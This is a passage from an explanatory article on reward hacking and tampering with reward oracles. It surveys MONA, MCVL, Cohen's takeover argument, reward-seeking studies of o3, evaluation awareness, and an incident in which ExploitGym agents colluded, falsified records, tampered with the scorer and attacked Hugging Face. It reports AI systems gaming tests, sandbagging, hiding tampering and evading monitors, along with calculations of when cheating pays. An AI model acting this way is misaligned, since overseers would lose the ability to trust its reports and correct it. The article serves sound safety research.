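MONA doesn't prevent hacks that need only one step. In the programming task, the agent sometimes wrote a solution that checked for each test input and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. The researchers discouraged this with the penalty for long code. A chatbot that flatters its user within a single reply is another example. The researchers argue that such hacks are usually easier to detect and less harmful, because one step gives the agent fewer ways to mislead its overseer or to move into situations that nobody understands.

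This argument depends on the size of a step, since a long enough step can contain an entire hack. Lindner told Filan that a designer should choose the largest step within which the model can't cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people couldn't recover from. For a research agent, this might mean assessing its approach after an hour instead of judging the final result after a day. More capable agents may need shorter steps, and the researchers don't know how short the steps would have to be for an agent far more capable than people.

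The other drawback is that the agent won't learn good strategies whose value the approver can't see. The paper's example is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts at first thought the move was a mistake and only later understood how good it was. An approver who shared their first impression would have given it a low score, so a MONA agent would probably not have learned to play it.

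Filan, who follows computer Go, considered this a weak example because Lee thought hard about the move instead of dismissing it, and commentators soon saw some sense in it. Some opening moves that Go programs introduced would be better examples, because people see their value only after playing out about ten further moves. An approver who could look that far ahead might still approve of them.

The researchers accept that MONA will lose some performance but expect it to do better than imitating people. They prove that if the forecasts equal the returns that some expert would get, the trained agent earns at least as much observed reward as the expert. At each step, the agent takes the action that would be best if the expert then took over, which can't be worse than the expert's own choice. Lindner pointed out that recognizing a good research proposal is much easier than thinking of one, so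 an agent that learns from approval could become a better researcher than its approver.

In all three of the original experiments, a multi-step plan could exploit a flaw in the observed reward, so avoiding such plans improved the true result. With an accurate reward, the same restriction would have drawbacks and no benefit. The researchers thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of 2025 and recommended improving monitoring first. They expected MONA to become useful once people could no longer rely on detecting hacks, or earlier where even a few hidden failures would be unacceptable.

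It is unclear how much performance would be lost in practice. Filan proposed measuring this by training a Go program with forecasts from a player of strong amateur level and seeing how far the program could surpass that player. Lindner liked the idea, but wanted most to see MONA tested on realistic tasks with language models. The team had first tried more complex tasks, but struggled to get even ordinary multi-step RL to work on them.

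## The incentive to corrupt the oracle itself

A penalty on the gap is only as reliable as the oracle's reading of the true reward. The oracle might be a program, an instrument or a person, and the agent may be able to influence any of them.

Let R̃ be the score that the oracle reports. As long as nobody interferes with an exact oracle, R̃ equals R*. But the designer sees only R̃, so the signed penalty becomes

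R̂ − λ(R̂ − R̃) = (1 − λ)R̂ + λR̃

At λ = 1 the agent receives R̃, so it gains nothing by tampering with the original reward channel but can gain by tampering with the oracle. At λ = 3 it receives 3R̃ − 2R̂, so each point added to the oracle's reading adds 3 to its reward. Suppose the cleaning robot removes 6 units of dirt, and its sensor and the oracle both read 6. If it then raises the oracle's reading to 10, it receives 10 at λ = 1, 14 at λ = 2 and 18 at λ = 3.

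The one-sided penalty limits this gain, because raising the oracle's reading above the observed reward earns nothing more. But a robot that has inflated its sensor reading to 10 while removing only 2 units still gains from corrupting the oracle. It receives 10 − 8λ if the oracle is accurate and 10 if the oracle reads 10. The difference is 8λ, which is 8 points when λ is 1 and 24 when λ is 3.

A heavier penalty also reduces the robot's reward more when an attempt to corrupt the oracle fails. If the robot inflates its score and then tries to corrupt the oracle, succeeding with probability s, it receives 10 − 8λ(1 − s) on average, compared with 6 for honest work. It therefore does better by tampering when s is above 1 − 1/(2λ), which is 50% at λ = 1, 75% at λ = 2 and 83% at λ = 3. Raising λ can deter only attempts that might fail, because the expected penalty is zero when s = 1.

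A flat penalty creates a similar incentive, since disabling the detector lets the agent avoid a penalty of p for every hack it would have flagged. The agent might also replace the program that applies the penalty. Everitt and Hutter point out that a reward function can't penalize the agent once the agent has replaced it.

### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram shows which parts of a system an agent could benefit from influencing. Squares represent the agent's decisions, diamonds the quantities it maximizes, and circles everything else. A solid arrow means one thing can directly affect another. A dotted arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it makes that decision.

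An agent can have a control incentive over something only if the arrows lead from a decision, through that thing, to a diamond. If every path from the thing to a diamond passes through the agent's own later decisions, the agent can gain only by making the thing more informative. For example, a robot might wipe its camera lens to see the dirt better.

The diagrams can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists, because an arrow shows only that an influence is possible. For example, the diagram for the signed penalty at λ = 1 has an arrow from the observed reward to the penalized reward, but the two effects of R̂ cancel.

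In the diagram for a gap penalty, the robot's action affects the floor, and the floor affects both the sensor and the oracle. The designer wants the robot to earn reward only along these paths. If the robot can also reach the sensor or the oracle directly, the diagram has further arrows that bypass the floor. Assuming that the agent can reach every part of the checking process, the designs compare as follows, with two versions of the approver:

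| Design | What the agent can have a control incentive over |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | The reward program and its inputs |
| Gap penalty | The oracle, its inputs and the program that computes the gap, as well as the reward program and its inputs (unless the penalty is signed and λ = 1) |
| Flat penalty | The detector, the evidence it reads and the program that applies the penalty, as well as the reward program and its inputs |
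| Approver who scores a proposal before the action | The description of the proposal |
| Approver who scores an action afterwards, with a one-step horizon | The approver and the channel that carries the score, but only through that one action |

Under ordinary reward, the agent gains nothing by corrupting the oracle, because the oracle doesn't affect the quantity the agent maximizes. Using the oracle to penalize the agent creates this effect, and with it an incentive to corrupt the oracle. The oracle then becomes a less trustworthy source for evaluating the agent, so the designer may want a second one that plays no part in training.

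The approver's advantage comes largely from the short horizon. Under a gap penalty with a long horizon, an agent can corrupt the oracle early in an episode and gain reward at every later step. MONA's theorem rules out this incentive because later states don't affect what training maximizes. Decoupled approval goes further, since corruption that adds the same amount to every answer doesn't change the average update, even though the agent has access to the channel.

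### The argument that advanced agents will intervene

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in 2022 that sufficiently advanced agents will take control of whatever provides their reward. In their example, the oracle is a magic box that is never wrong. It displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the state of the world is. A camera reads the number, and the agent receives it as reward.

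At first, two hypotheses explain the agent's rewards equally well. The reward could be the number on the box or the number the camera sees. The agent can find out which is right by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. Its reward becomes 1, which rules out the first hypothesis. From then on, it earns the most by keeping the paper there and stopping anyone from removing it.

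The argument has six premises, which Cohen (2022), in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, defends one by one.

1. An advanced agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does, so it will think of the camera. Critics object that a trained agent may never ask where its reward comes from, because it has learned to want something else.
2. The agent understands the value of learning and acts on it, so it will run the test if the test is worthwhile. Some designs avoid this. An agent that has to stay close to what a person would do, for example, will rarely try an experiment that no person would. Cohen accepts this exception but expects developers to drop such restrictions as agents surpass people.
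3. The agent has no strong initial bias against the camera hypothesis. A chess program probably has one, because "winning brings reward" is a much simpler theory than one about a memory cell in a computer that records the winner. Cohen grants this for chess but expects agents that do useful work in the real world to model cameras and computers anyway.
4. The test is cheap. It is not cheap for an agent with a short horizon. A test that takes 5 steps uses half of a ten-step horizon but only 0.5% of a horizon of 1,000 steps.
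5. If nobody can find a theoretical reason why something is impossible, an agent with enough possible actions can probably do it. Physical isolation might supply such a reason. Cohen has proposed sealing the agent in a box with a human operator and ending the episode if anything threatens the seal.
6. An advanced agent can beat people who try to stop it, if winning is possible at all. Cohen applies this only to agents able to take over critical infrastructure, and makes no claim about one that is merely as clever as Einstein.

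The test is also impossible if the agent has stopped receiving rewards and knows it. It then can't rule out either hypothesis, so Cohen expects it to pursue both. It would put the paper in front of the camera and also try to raise the number on the box by improving the world.

The argument doesn't apply to an agent that violates any one of these premises, but it may apply to others. Cohen personally estimates at most a 10% chance that every dangerously advanced agent built by developers who make no effort to avoid the premises will violate at least one. That estimate depends heavily on how common short horizons and imitation turn out to be.

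A penalty does not violate any of the premises, since the penalized reward is also a number that reaches the agent through some physical process. In Cohen's example of a detector, the designer never gives a reward above 0.9 and deters any plan that the agent itself predicts will bring more. An agent that controlled its reward would set it just low enough to avoid detection.

### Does training on reward make an agent want reward?

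The critics object to the first premise because, in training, a reward strengthens whatever behaviour came before it. A robot rewarded for cleaning might come to pursue clean floors, and it would then have no reason to fool the oracle if it later discovered how. Their main example is people. The brain learns from dopamine, but most people don't devote their lives to getting more of it.

This objection applies to agents that plan. It gives little protection against tampering that the agent finds by accident, as in the diamond game, because training reinforces a successful hack whatever the agent was trying to do.

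Cohen replies that people have innate drives as well as learned ones, so the human case shows little about an agent that learns only from reward. Cohen also describes an agent that has to play a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it must work out what earns points in each game and then pursue it. Cohen expects an agent that has learned this strategy to find that it works elsewhere too. This last step is the weakest, because an agent might chase the score in an unfamiliar game but still do what its user wants in a task it already understands.

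Debate continues over which algorithms and training conditions produce reward-seeking. *When is reward ever the optimization target* cites an argument by the writer gwern that a broad range of RL algorithms do optimize reward. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, which fits Cohen's video-game example. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as only one of several motivations that would do equally well in training, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

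The best evidence comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, in which Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what models believed about their grader. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. They fine-tuned one copy of each version on invented documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty, and a second copy on documents describing the reverse. Both copies then faced a programming task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

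| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader supposedly rewards finishing | Broke the promise if the grader supposedly rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the later version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. Training a model to exploit flawed tests had a similar effect. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shifted its coding style towards the grader's supposed preferences by an average of 33 percentage points before such training and 86 after it.

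These results count against the view that training on reward rarely produces an agent that cares about reward. But the measure doesn't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it for another purpose, such as avoiding further changes to itself. It also doesn't test whether a model would corrupt the grader, only whether it obeys. On some tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the o3 versions searched for or read the grading script in up to a third of the samples, but reading a script isn't tampering with it. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* tested something closer to tampering. It placed language models in four games with hidden loopholes, one of which involved reward tampering, and found that the models often learned to exploit the loopholes.

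### Moving the oracle out of reach

The simplest reply is to consult the oracle only after the episode, when the agent can no longer act. This prevents the agent from reacting to the oracle's reading, but its earlier actions can still affect that reading. A robot that expects an inspection in the evening could sweep the dirt under the carpet. It could also start a program that alters the oracle's records after the episode. Cohen makes a similar point about off-switches, which don't stop a helper program the agent has already launched.

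In a simulator, the designer can better protect the oracle by saving the exact state and computing the true reward from it on a machine the agent can't reach. The agent can then affect the oracle only through the task itself. Outside a simulator, the oracle needs information from the world, and the agent may be able to falsify it.

The same problem limits physical separation. A separate computer protects the oracle's program and its output, but not what its camera sees. Everitt and Hutter note that separation can even remove a restraint on tampering. If the agent and the reward program share a camera, covering the lens also blinds the agent, which may need to see to work. If the oracle has its own camera, the agent can cover it without losing any information. Everitt and Hutter also doubt that isolation and encryption will keep working as agents become more capable, since such agents may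 find a way around most defences.

### Judging plans by the present reward function

Another approach lets the agent change its reward program but removes the benefit of doing so. In *current-reward-function optimization*, the agent simulates the results of a plan and scores them with its current reward function, even if the plan would change that function. An ordinary agent planning at time k maximizes the sum of R(sₜ; θₜ) over future steps t, where θₜ denotes the reward parameters at step t. An agent using current-reward-function optimization instead maximizes the sum of R(sₜ; θₖ), which keeps the parameters fixed at their values at time k.

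In the diamond game, an ordinary agent expects 4 points per step from flipping the rock parameter and pushing all four objects into the goal. An agent that judges plans by its current reward function still counts each rock as −1, so it expects −2 per step from the same plan. It delivers only the diamond instead, which brings 1.

Everitt and colleagues used this method for the agent that didn't tamper in their word-pushing version of the game. It learned separate estimates for the number of rocks and diamonds in the goal, and maximized whichever one the current rule specified. If it had pushed the word by accident, though, it would have started collecting rocks.

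The agent may also resist corrections. Everitt and Hutter describe a game in which the reward function wrongly favours rocks until the agent visits the user, who corrects it. If the agent anticipates that a new reward function would change its later behaviour, it avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. If it plans as though its current function will guide its later actions, it has no reason to avoid the user. By the same reasoning, the first kind of agent might stop a designer from repairing a faulty oracle, while the second would allow the repair but wouldn't protect the oracle from accidents.

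The method also needs a reward function that can score imagined situations. An oracle that is a program can do this, but a human inspector can't check a simulated floor. Everitt and Hutter add that the reward function must not affect the world directly. If other agents can read it, for example, the agent might change its reward function to convince them that it will cooperate.

The agent can still tamper with the inputs. If the current program scores what its camera sees, a plan to put a picture in front of the camera gets a high score. Everitt and Hutter propose scoring the agent's beliefs about the world instead of the camera image, since a robot that has covered its own camera can still know that the floor is dirty. The program then has to interpret those beliefs correctly, or the agent could exploit its mistakes. Cohen considers this remedy unworkable in general because it would require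 the designer to supply an accurate model of the world.

### Modification-Considering Value Learning

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, turned a related idea into a training method, MCVL. Many RL algorithms store their experiences in a *replay buffer* and learn from random samples of it. MCVL checks an experience before it enters the buffer:

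1. The agent takes an action and observes the reward. If the reward is close to what its learned reward model predicts, the experience enters the buffer without further checks.
2. Otherwise, the algorithm trains two copies of the agent for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without it.
3. It simulates both copies and scores them with the original agent's present estimates of reward.
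4. If the copy with the new experience scores lower, the algorithm discards the experience and resets the environment.

The score of a simulated run adds up n predicted rewards and an estimate of everything that follows:

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ)

In the researchers' version of the diamond game, a switch changes the observed reward for a rock from −1 to +10. A copy trained on the changed reward learns to push rocks. Under the present estimates, pushing rocks is still bad, so this copy scores lower and the experience never enters the buffer.

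Opryshko and colleagues prove that if every score is within ε of the true return, MCVL rejects any experience that would lower the true return by more than 2ε and accepts any that would raise it by more than 2ε. For example, if the scores are accurate to within 5 points, an accepted experience can lower the true return by at most 10. But ε isn't guaranteed to be small, and the limit applies to each experience separately, so small losses could add up.

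The researchers tested MCVL in four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, with ten runs of each. In one robot task, an arm could earn 50 extra points by staying in a small region for 15 consecutive steps, as if it were holding down a button. The standard algorithms learned to hack, while in all seven environments MCVL's true performance was comparable to that of an agent trained on the true reward. On the robot tasks, MCVL took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long to train.

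A simpler method did nearly as well. The researchers trained a reward model on early data without hacks, froze it, and used its predictions in place of the observed reward. This matched training on the true reward in five of the seven environments. It failed in the gridworld with the absent supervisor, where nine of the ten runs did worse than the worst run trained on the true reward. The check therefore matters most when the early data isn't enough to train the reward model well.

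Discarding suspicious experiences also worked better than giving them a large negative reward. The penalized experiences built up in the buffer and made both copies less likely to hack. The copies then behaved alike, so comparing them became a less reliable way to detect the next hack.

MCVL doesn't need an oracle during training, which removes one thing the agent could tamper with, but it needs some early experience without hacks. In the one environment where the researchers varied the amount of this experience, MCVL did no better than the standard algorithm when it had none. It also can't correct a reward that was wrong from the start. If the early data teaches the agent to value the targets in the boat race, circling the lagoon to hit them gets a high score.

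Falsified inputs are a problem here too. In the tomato environment, where a bucket makes every plant look watered, MCVL worked only because the researchers gave it a simulation that tracked which plants were really watered. A designer outside a simulator would have to get that information from a source the agent can't falsify.

Gradual tampering might also go undetected. The first step skips the check when the observed reward is close to the prediction (in the gridworlds, within 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1). An agent that raised its reward by less than this would avoid the check. The reward model would then learn from the inflated reward and raise its prediction slightly, which could allow another small increase. Checking every experience would close this gap but take longer.

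MCVL also relies on the agent having no access to the replay buffer or the estimates used to score the two copies. In all seven environments, these are outside the simulated world, so the experiments don't show what would happen if an agent could edit its own training code.

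## What changes when the agent is deployed

After training with an oracle ends, people use the agent for their own tasks. A penalty acts only through training updates, so it has no further effect on a deployed agent that has stopped learning. That agent's behaviour depends on what it learned earlier. The designer also no longer has the test environment's program for computing the true reward, or an evaluation that the agent can't reach.

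### Substitutes for the true reward

Suppose a company asks an agent to reduce the number of customer complaints. The agent would be cheating if it hid the complaint form, but not if it fixed a faulty product. But it might instead send a voucher to every unhappy customer, and the manager may have no opinion about this until it happens. Until someone decides what the reward for sending vouchers should be, there is no true reward to compute.

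Where the goal is clear, designers use substitutes for the true reward. For code, the usual substitute is a set of tests that the agent can't see while it works. These hidden tests easily expose a program that only returns the expected answers to the visible tests, but they are much worse at exposing rare bugs. A program that fails on 1% of inputs will pass 20 hidden tests with random inputs about 82% of the time. Catching it 95% of the time would take about 300 tests.

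Expert reviewers can judge things that tests don't cover, such as whether other programmers can maintain the code. But they are slow, they disagree with each other, and they miss mistakes. An agent trained on their verdicts learns to produce work that looks right to them.

A designer who uses hidden tests to measure the gap is measuring the difference between the observed reward and the hidden-test score. If a program passes both the visible and hidden tests but occasionally corrupts a customer's data, the measured gap is zero, so no penalty weight will discourage the bug.

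### An outside reference for machine-learning agents

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) introduces a benchmark that compares the score an agent reports with a trusted one. Each agent gets a folder with data, a program that trains a model and a program that evaluates it. The agent's goal is to raise the model's score on test data. In the three tasks, the model predicts credit risk, classifies small images, or decides whether a sentence is positive or negative.

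The agent can edit any file in the folder, so it can cheat by changing the evaluation program. It can also train the model on the test data, which should stay unseen until the end. Atinafu and Cohen tried two protections. One computes the score with an untouched copy of the evaluation code outside the folder, and the other blocks access to the test data during training. They ran a scripted attack that always tries both kinds of cheating, and ordinary agents with instructions only to improve the score:

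| Protection | Scripted attack changes the evaluation | Scripted attack trains on test data | Ordinary agents: episodes with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Succeeds | Succeeds | 50% |
| Outside evaluation | Fails | Succeeds | 0% |
| Test data blocked | Succeeds | Fails | 50% |
| Both | Fails | Fails | 0% |

All the cheating by ordinary agents consisted of changes to the evaluation. None of them tried to read the test data during training.

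The benchmark's 50% figure counts any edit to the evaluation program as an attempt to tamper, even if the edit is harmless. The results also combine two agent designs in equal numbers, so the rate would be exactly one half if one design edited the program every time and the other never did. Both designs ran on small, older language models, TinyLlama and Qwen1.5-7B, so the figure is weak evidence of how often current models would edit the program. The finding about the protections is more solid, because an agent can't change a score by editing a program that isn't used to calculate it.

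An outside evaluation still does not detect the other kind of cheating, training on the test data. A model that has done this also gets a high score from the untouched code, so there is no gap between the two scores to penalize, even though the model is no better on new data.

The benchmark's reported and reference scores also differed in some control runs, where the agent changed nothing. This happened in 7 of 120 unprotected runs with TinyLlama and 4 of 120 with Qwen. Atinafu and Cohen classified these runs as inconclusive because the logs showed no edits and no access to test data. An absolute penalty would have reduced the agent's reward in all of them.

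The outside evaluation increased the median running time of ordinary agents by 25–31%, a modest slowdown in exchange for removing this form of tampering. But even the trusted score is a substitute for what a bank would want from a credit model, since a model that does well on old applications may do badly in a recession.

### Does an aversion to tampering last?

One reason to make a penalty larger than the gap is to leave the agent averse to tampering where nobody checks. Designers can't penalize every kind of tampering in advance, so the aversion also has to carry over to kinds that never came up in training.

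In Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues trained a language model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating. In the earliest tasks, the model earned reward by echoing a user's political views. In later ones, it could alter a checklist to make unfinished work look finished. The researchers then gave the model access to a version of its own training code, which it had never had during training.

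The model rewrote its reward function in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 1 in 730, and in seven of those it also hid the change. A model trained only to be helpful never tampered in 100,000 trials. If its true rate were above 3 in 100,000, at least one case would very likely have appeared.

Denison and colleagues then retrained the model to stop it from flattering users. This resembles the position of a designer who, after deployment, notices a mild form of misbehaviour and trains against it without knowing about the more serious form. The retraining reduced tampering substantially, but the model still tampered significantly more often than the model that had never learned to cheat. General training to be helpful, honest and harmless made no significant difference.

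Retraining had an effect in the same direction as in Countdown-Code, where penalties also reduced cheating on other programming tasks. However, the setup was artificial. The researchers deliberately rewarded dishonesty, told the model it was in training, and gave it a private place to write its plans. They made no claim about models in everyday use. Still, a low rate can matter at scale, since a model that tampered once in 730 opportunities would do so about 1,400 times in a million.

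A designer who leaves some reward hacks unpenalized risks wrong scores on those tasks and misbehavior on others. Højmark and colleagues cite MacDiarmid et al. (2025), among others, as evidence that training on open reward hacking makes models misbehave more on prompts unlike those in training. Inoculation prompting, which tells the model about the loophole during training, only partly prevents this.

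### Avoiding tampering or satisfying the grader

An agent that never tampers while an oracle checks its work may have learned to avoid tampering. It may instead have learned to do whatever its grader rewards, and avoid tampering only because the oracle penalizes it. Both kinds of agent get the same reward in training.

An agent that avoids tampering only because of the penalty and an agent that is averse to tampering itself can behave differently once checks become rare. Suppose the first agent still cares about its score, faces a penalty of 2 and succeeds in 30% of its honest attempts. In training, an exact oracle checks every attempt, so the agent does better by being honest. If it believes that only one attempt in ten will be checked after deployment, a hack is worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 to it on average, compared with 0.3 for an honest attempt. The second agent would not make this calculation.

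The experiments with OpenAI's o3 suggest that training can produce the agent that calculates. Later versions kept or broke their promise largely according to what they believed the grader wanted. In 14 programming evaluations, Højmark and colleagues instilled beliefs about harmless matters of style, such as which kind of quotation mark the grader prefers. On average, the models again increasingly followed the grader over users and developers as training went on. Their choices changed much less when neither party to the conflict was the grader, so training had not simply made the models more responsive to everything in the documents.

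A larger penalty may not help with this, because an agent that predicts the grader correctly does nothing that the grader would penalize. When the agent predicts wrongly, the penalty may only correct its belief about what graders reward in that kind of task. Højmark and colleagues point to preliminary evidence from an earlier experiment, in which alignment training carried over significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

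Another case comes from Anthropic's documentation of Claude Mythos. The model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A detector for implausibly high scores would have missed this, and a penalty proportional to the gap would have been smaller than for a perfect score.

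Reading a model's written reasoning reveals only some of its reward-seeking. On evaluations designed to bring out reward-seeking, the two o3 versions tested reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but chose the action aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so in some transcripts they must have chosen that action without writing about the grader.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports that the effect did not replicate on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. This was a single attempt, made during a training course, and Olmo's training differed from o3's, so the two results don't contradict each other. They suggest that reward-seeking depends on how a model is trained and doesn't follow from reinforcement learning alone.

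The variety of the training tasks may be one of the causes. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, a model that rarely reasons about reward at first can still end up doing so most of the time if its training tasks are varied enough. When variety and the initial probability of such reasoning are both plotted on logarithmic scales, the boundary between models that end up this way and those that don't is almost a straight line. Each tenfold drop in the initial probability can therefore be offset by multiplying the variety by a roughly constant factor.

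Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces trait selection decomposition, a formal way to measure these pressures and describe quantitatively why a trait becomes more common during training. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. The standard remedy for a model that has learned the wrong goal is to add situations in which the wrong and right goals lead to different behaviour. This makes training more varied, so if the prediction is correct, the remedy could also encourage the model to seek reward.

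### When a model suspects a test

An agent's behavior when it believes nobody is checking should show whether its aversion to tampering is real, but creating that belief in a test is becoming difficult. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and found that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

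Considering a possibility isn't the same as believing it, so the figure doesn't mean that the model was 96% sure. But it leaves very few cases that show what the model does when it doesn't think about being tested. Højmark and colleagues report, for example, that when a prompt contained a conflict between what the grader and the user wanted, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and wrote the code the user's way. Another model sided with the user explicitly because it expected graders to reward that. This is one reason the researchers changed the models' beliefs through fine-tuning instead of stating the grader's preferences in the prompt.

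A model that suspects it is being tested during real work might behave well there too, much as random inspections would deter an agent that can't see whether its supervisor is present. This protection lasts only as long as the model can't tell tests from real work. Real work contains many details that are hard to imitate in a test, and a model that learns to recognize them could behave like the agent that took the shortcut only when its supervisor was away.

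Developers can also monitor the agent after deployment, usually with a second AI model that reads the agent's actions and written reasoning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties of AI systems that make such monitoring possible and found that many are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A detection rate measured on one model may therefore overestimate the rate for the next.

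### The attack on Hugging Face

In most simulators, the evaluation is outside the world that the agent can affect. An agent that works on real computers has to be isolated from its evaluation by other means, and in July 2026 that isolation failed at OpenAI. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at the company investigating the failure.

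According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible because the weakness couldn't be used this way, so an agent given one of them could pass only by cheating.

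The agents were meant to have no contact with one another, but they shared an internal service. About 1,200 of them found each other through it and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Within hours of making contact, the agents had found a general way to produce correct flags without doing the tasks. As METR understands it, the scorer checked only the flag, so the agents could have used this method immediately. But they believed it would also read the record of their actions and disqualify any agent that had obtained the flag in the wrong way.

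These agents did not give up on cheating, although this belief should have had the same effect as a detector with a large penalty. They spent days on joint projects to make a cheat look legitimate, including attempts to alter their own records and tamper with the scorer. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work, and the agents seem to have carried it out more to learn how the scorer worked than to steal answers. When an agent has no honest way to succeed, the threat of detection can lead it to work on hiding its cheating.

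Some agents also joined experiments that put their own task at risk to get information for the others. The conditions for a large enough penalty all assume that an agent compares its own rewards. A penalty for one agent's failure has less effect on an agent that accepts failure to help a group.

Isolation is also harder to maintain with many agents. If each of 1,200 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a weakness, the chance that at least one finds it is about 70%. If the agents can communicate, that one can tell the others. Separate sandboxes therefore provide much less protection if they share any service through which information can pass.

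METR also found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained falsified passages, all small in scale. Such passages could mislead any oracle or detector that relies on an agent's records to decide whether tampering took place. The investigation was itself limited because the transcripts were so long that the researchers had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

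OpenAI's own infrastructure was then compromised. METR's investigation did not cover this, but OpenAI described it in a presentation at Black Hat, a security conference. If agents could change an evaluation's settings on such systems, an oracle that depended on those settings would become unreliable, and a penalty based on its readings could reward the wrong behaviour.

Agents on a hacking benchmark have the skills and the instructions to break into software, so the attack is weak evidence of how often agents in other jobs would do the same. But it took place during one of the company's own tests, and evaluations that customers run on their own computers will often have weaker protection.

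### Uses for an oracle before and after deployment

An exact oracle in a test environment still lets researchers compare training methods by the true reward they produce. The comparison needs enough runs, because hacking often appears in only some of them. If a method fails in 30% of runs, there is about a 34% chance of seeing no failures in three runs, but only about a 3% chance in ten.

Researchers can also use it to choose a penalty. With known answers, they can measure how often honest attempts succeed and how often the detector is right, then calculate the smallest penalty that gives honest work a higher expected reward than tampering. ExploitGym illustrates why the tests should include the hardest tasks the agent may meet, since the penalty has to be largest where honest work can't succeed. Removing impossible tasks, or letting the agent report them without losing reward, would also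 reduce the incentive to tamper.

Detectors need cases with known answers too. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) created such cases by planting hidden behaviours in language models through the models' instructions. They then trained an auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, to investigate the models and find these behaviours. Even though the right answers were known, the auditor learned under the first two rewards they tried to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established. Having a judge compare two investigations of the same model worked better.

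Rosu and Wang also found that they had to include models with nothing to hide in the training, or the auditor would raise too many false alarms. These models made up half of the training in their best version. The trained auditor scored 72.7 for the quality of its investigations, compared with 68.0 for Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model without this training.

A detector's results on such a balanced set can be misleading once the agent is deployed, when tampering is much rarer. Suppose a detector flags 90% of tampering and 1% of honest work. If half of the test cases involve tampering, 99% of its flags are right. If tampering happens once in 730 cases, as in the experiment by Denison and colleagues, only about 11% of its flags are right. Automatic penalties would then fall mostly on honest work, so the designer would do better to have someone review each flag first.

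After deployment, experts can still establish the true reward for a small, randomly chosen fraction of the agent's work. This sample has to include work that the detector did not flag, because otherwise nobody learns what the detector misses. It also has to contain many items. If the rate of tampering is 1 in 730, a sample of 500 would contain no tampering about half of the time, and experts would need a sample of about 2,200 for a 95% chance of finding at least one case. They also need records that the agent could not have altered.
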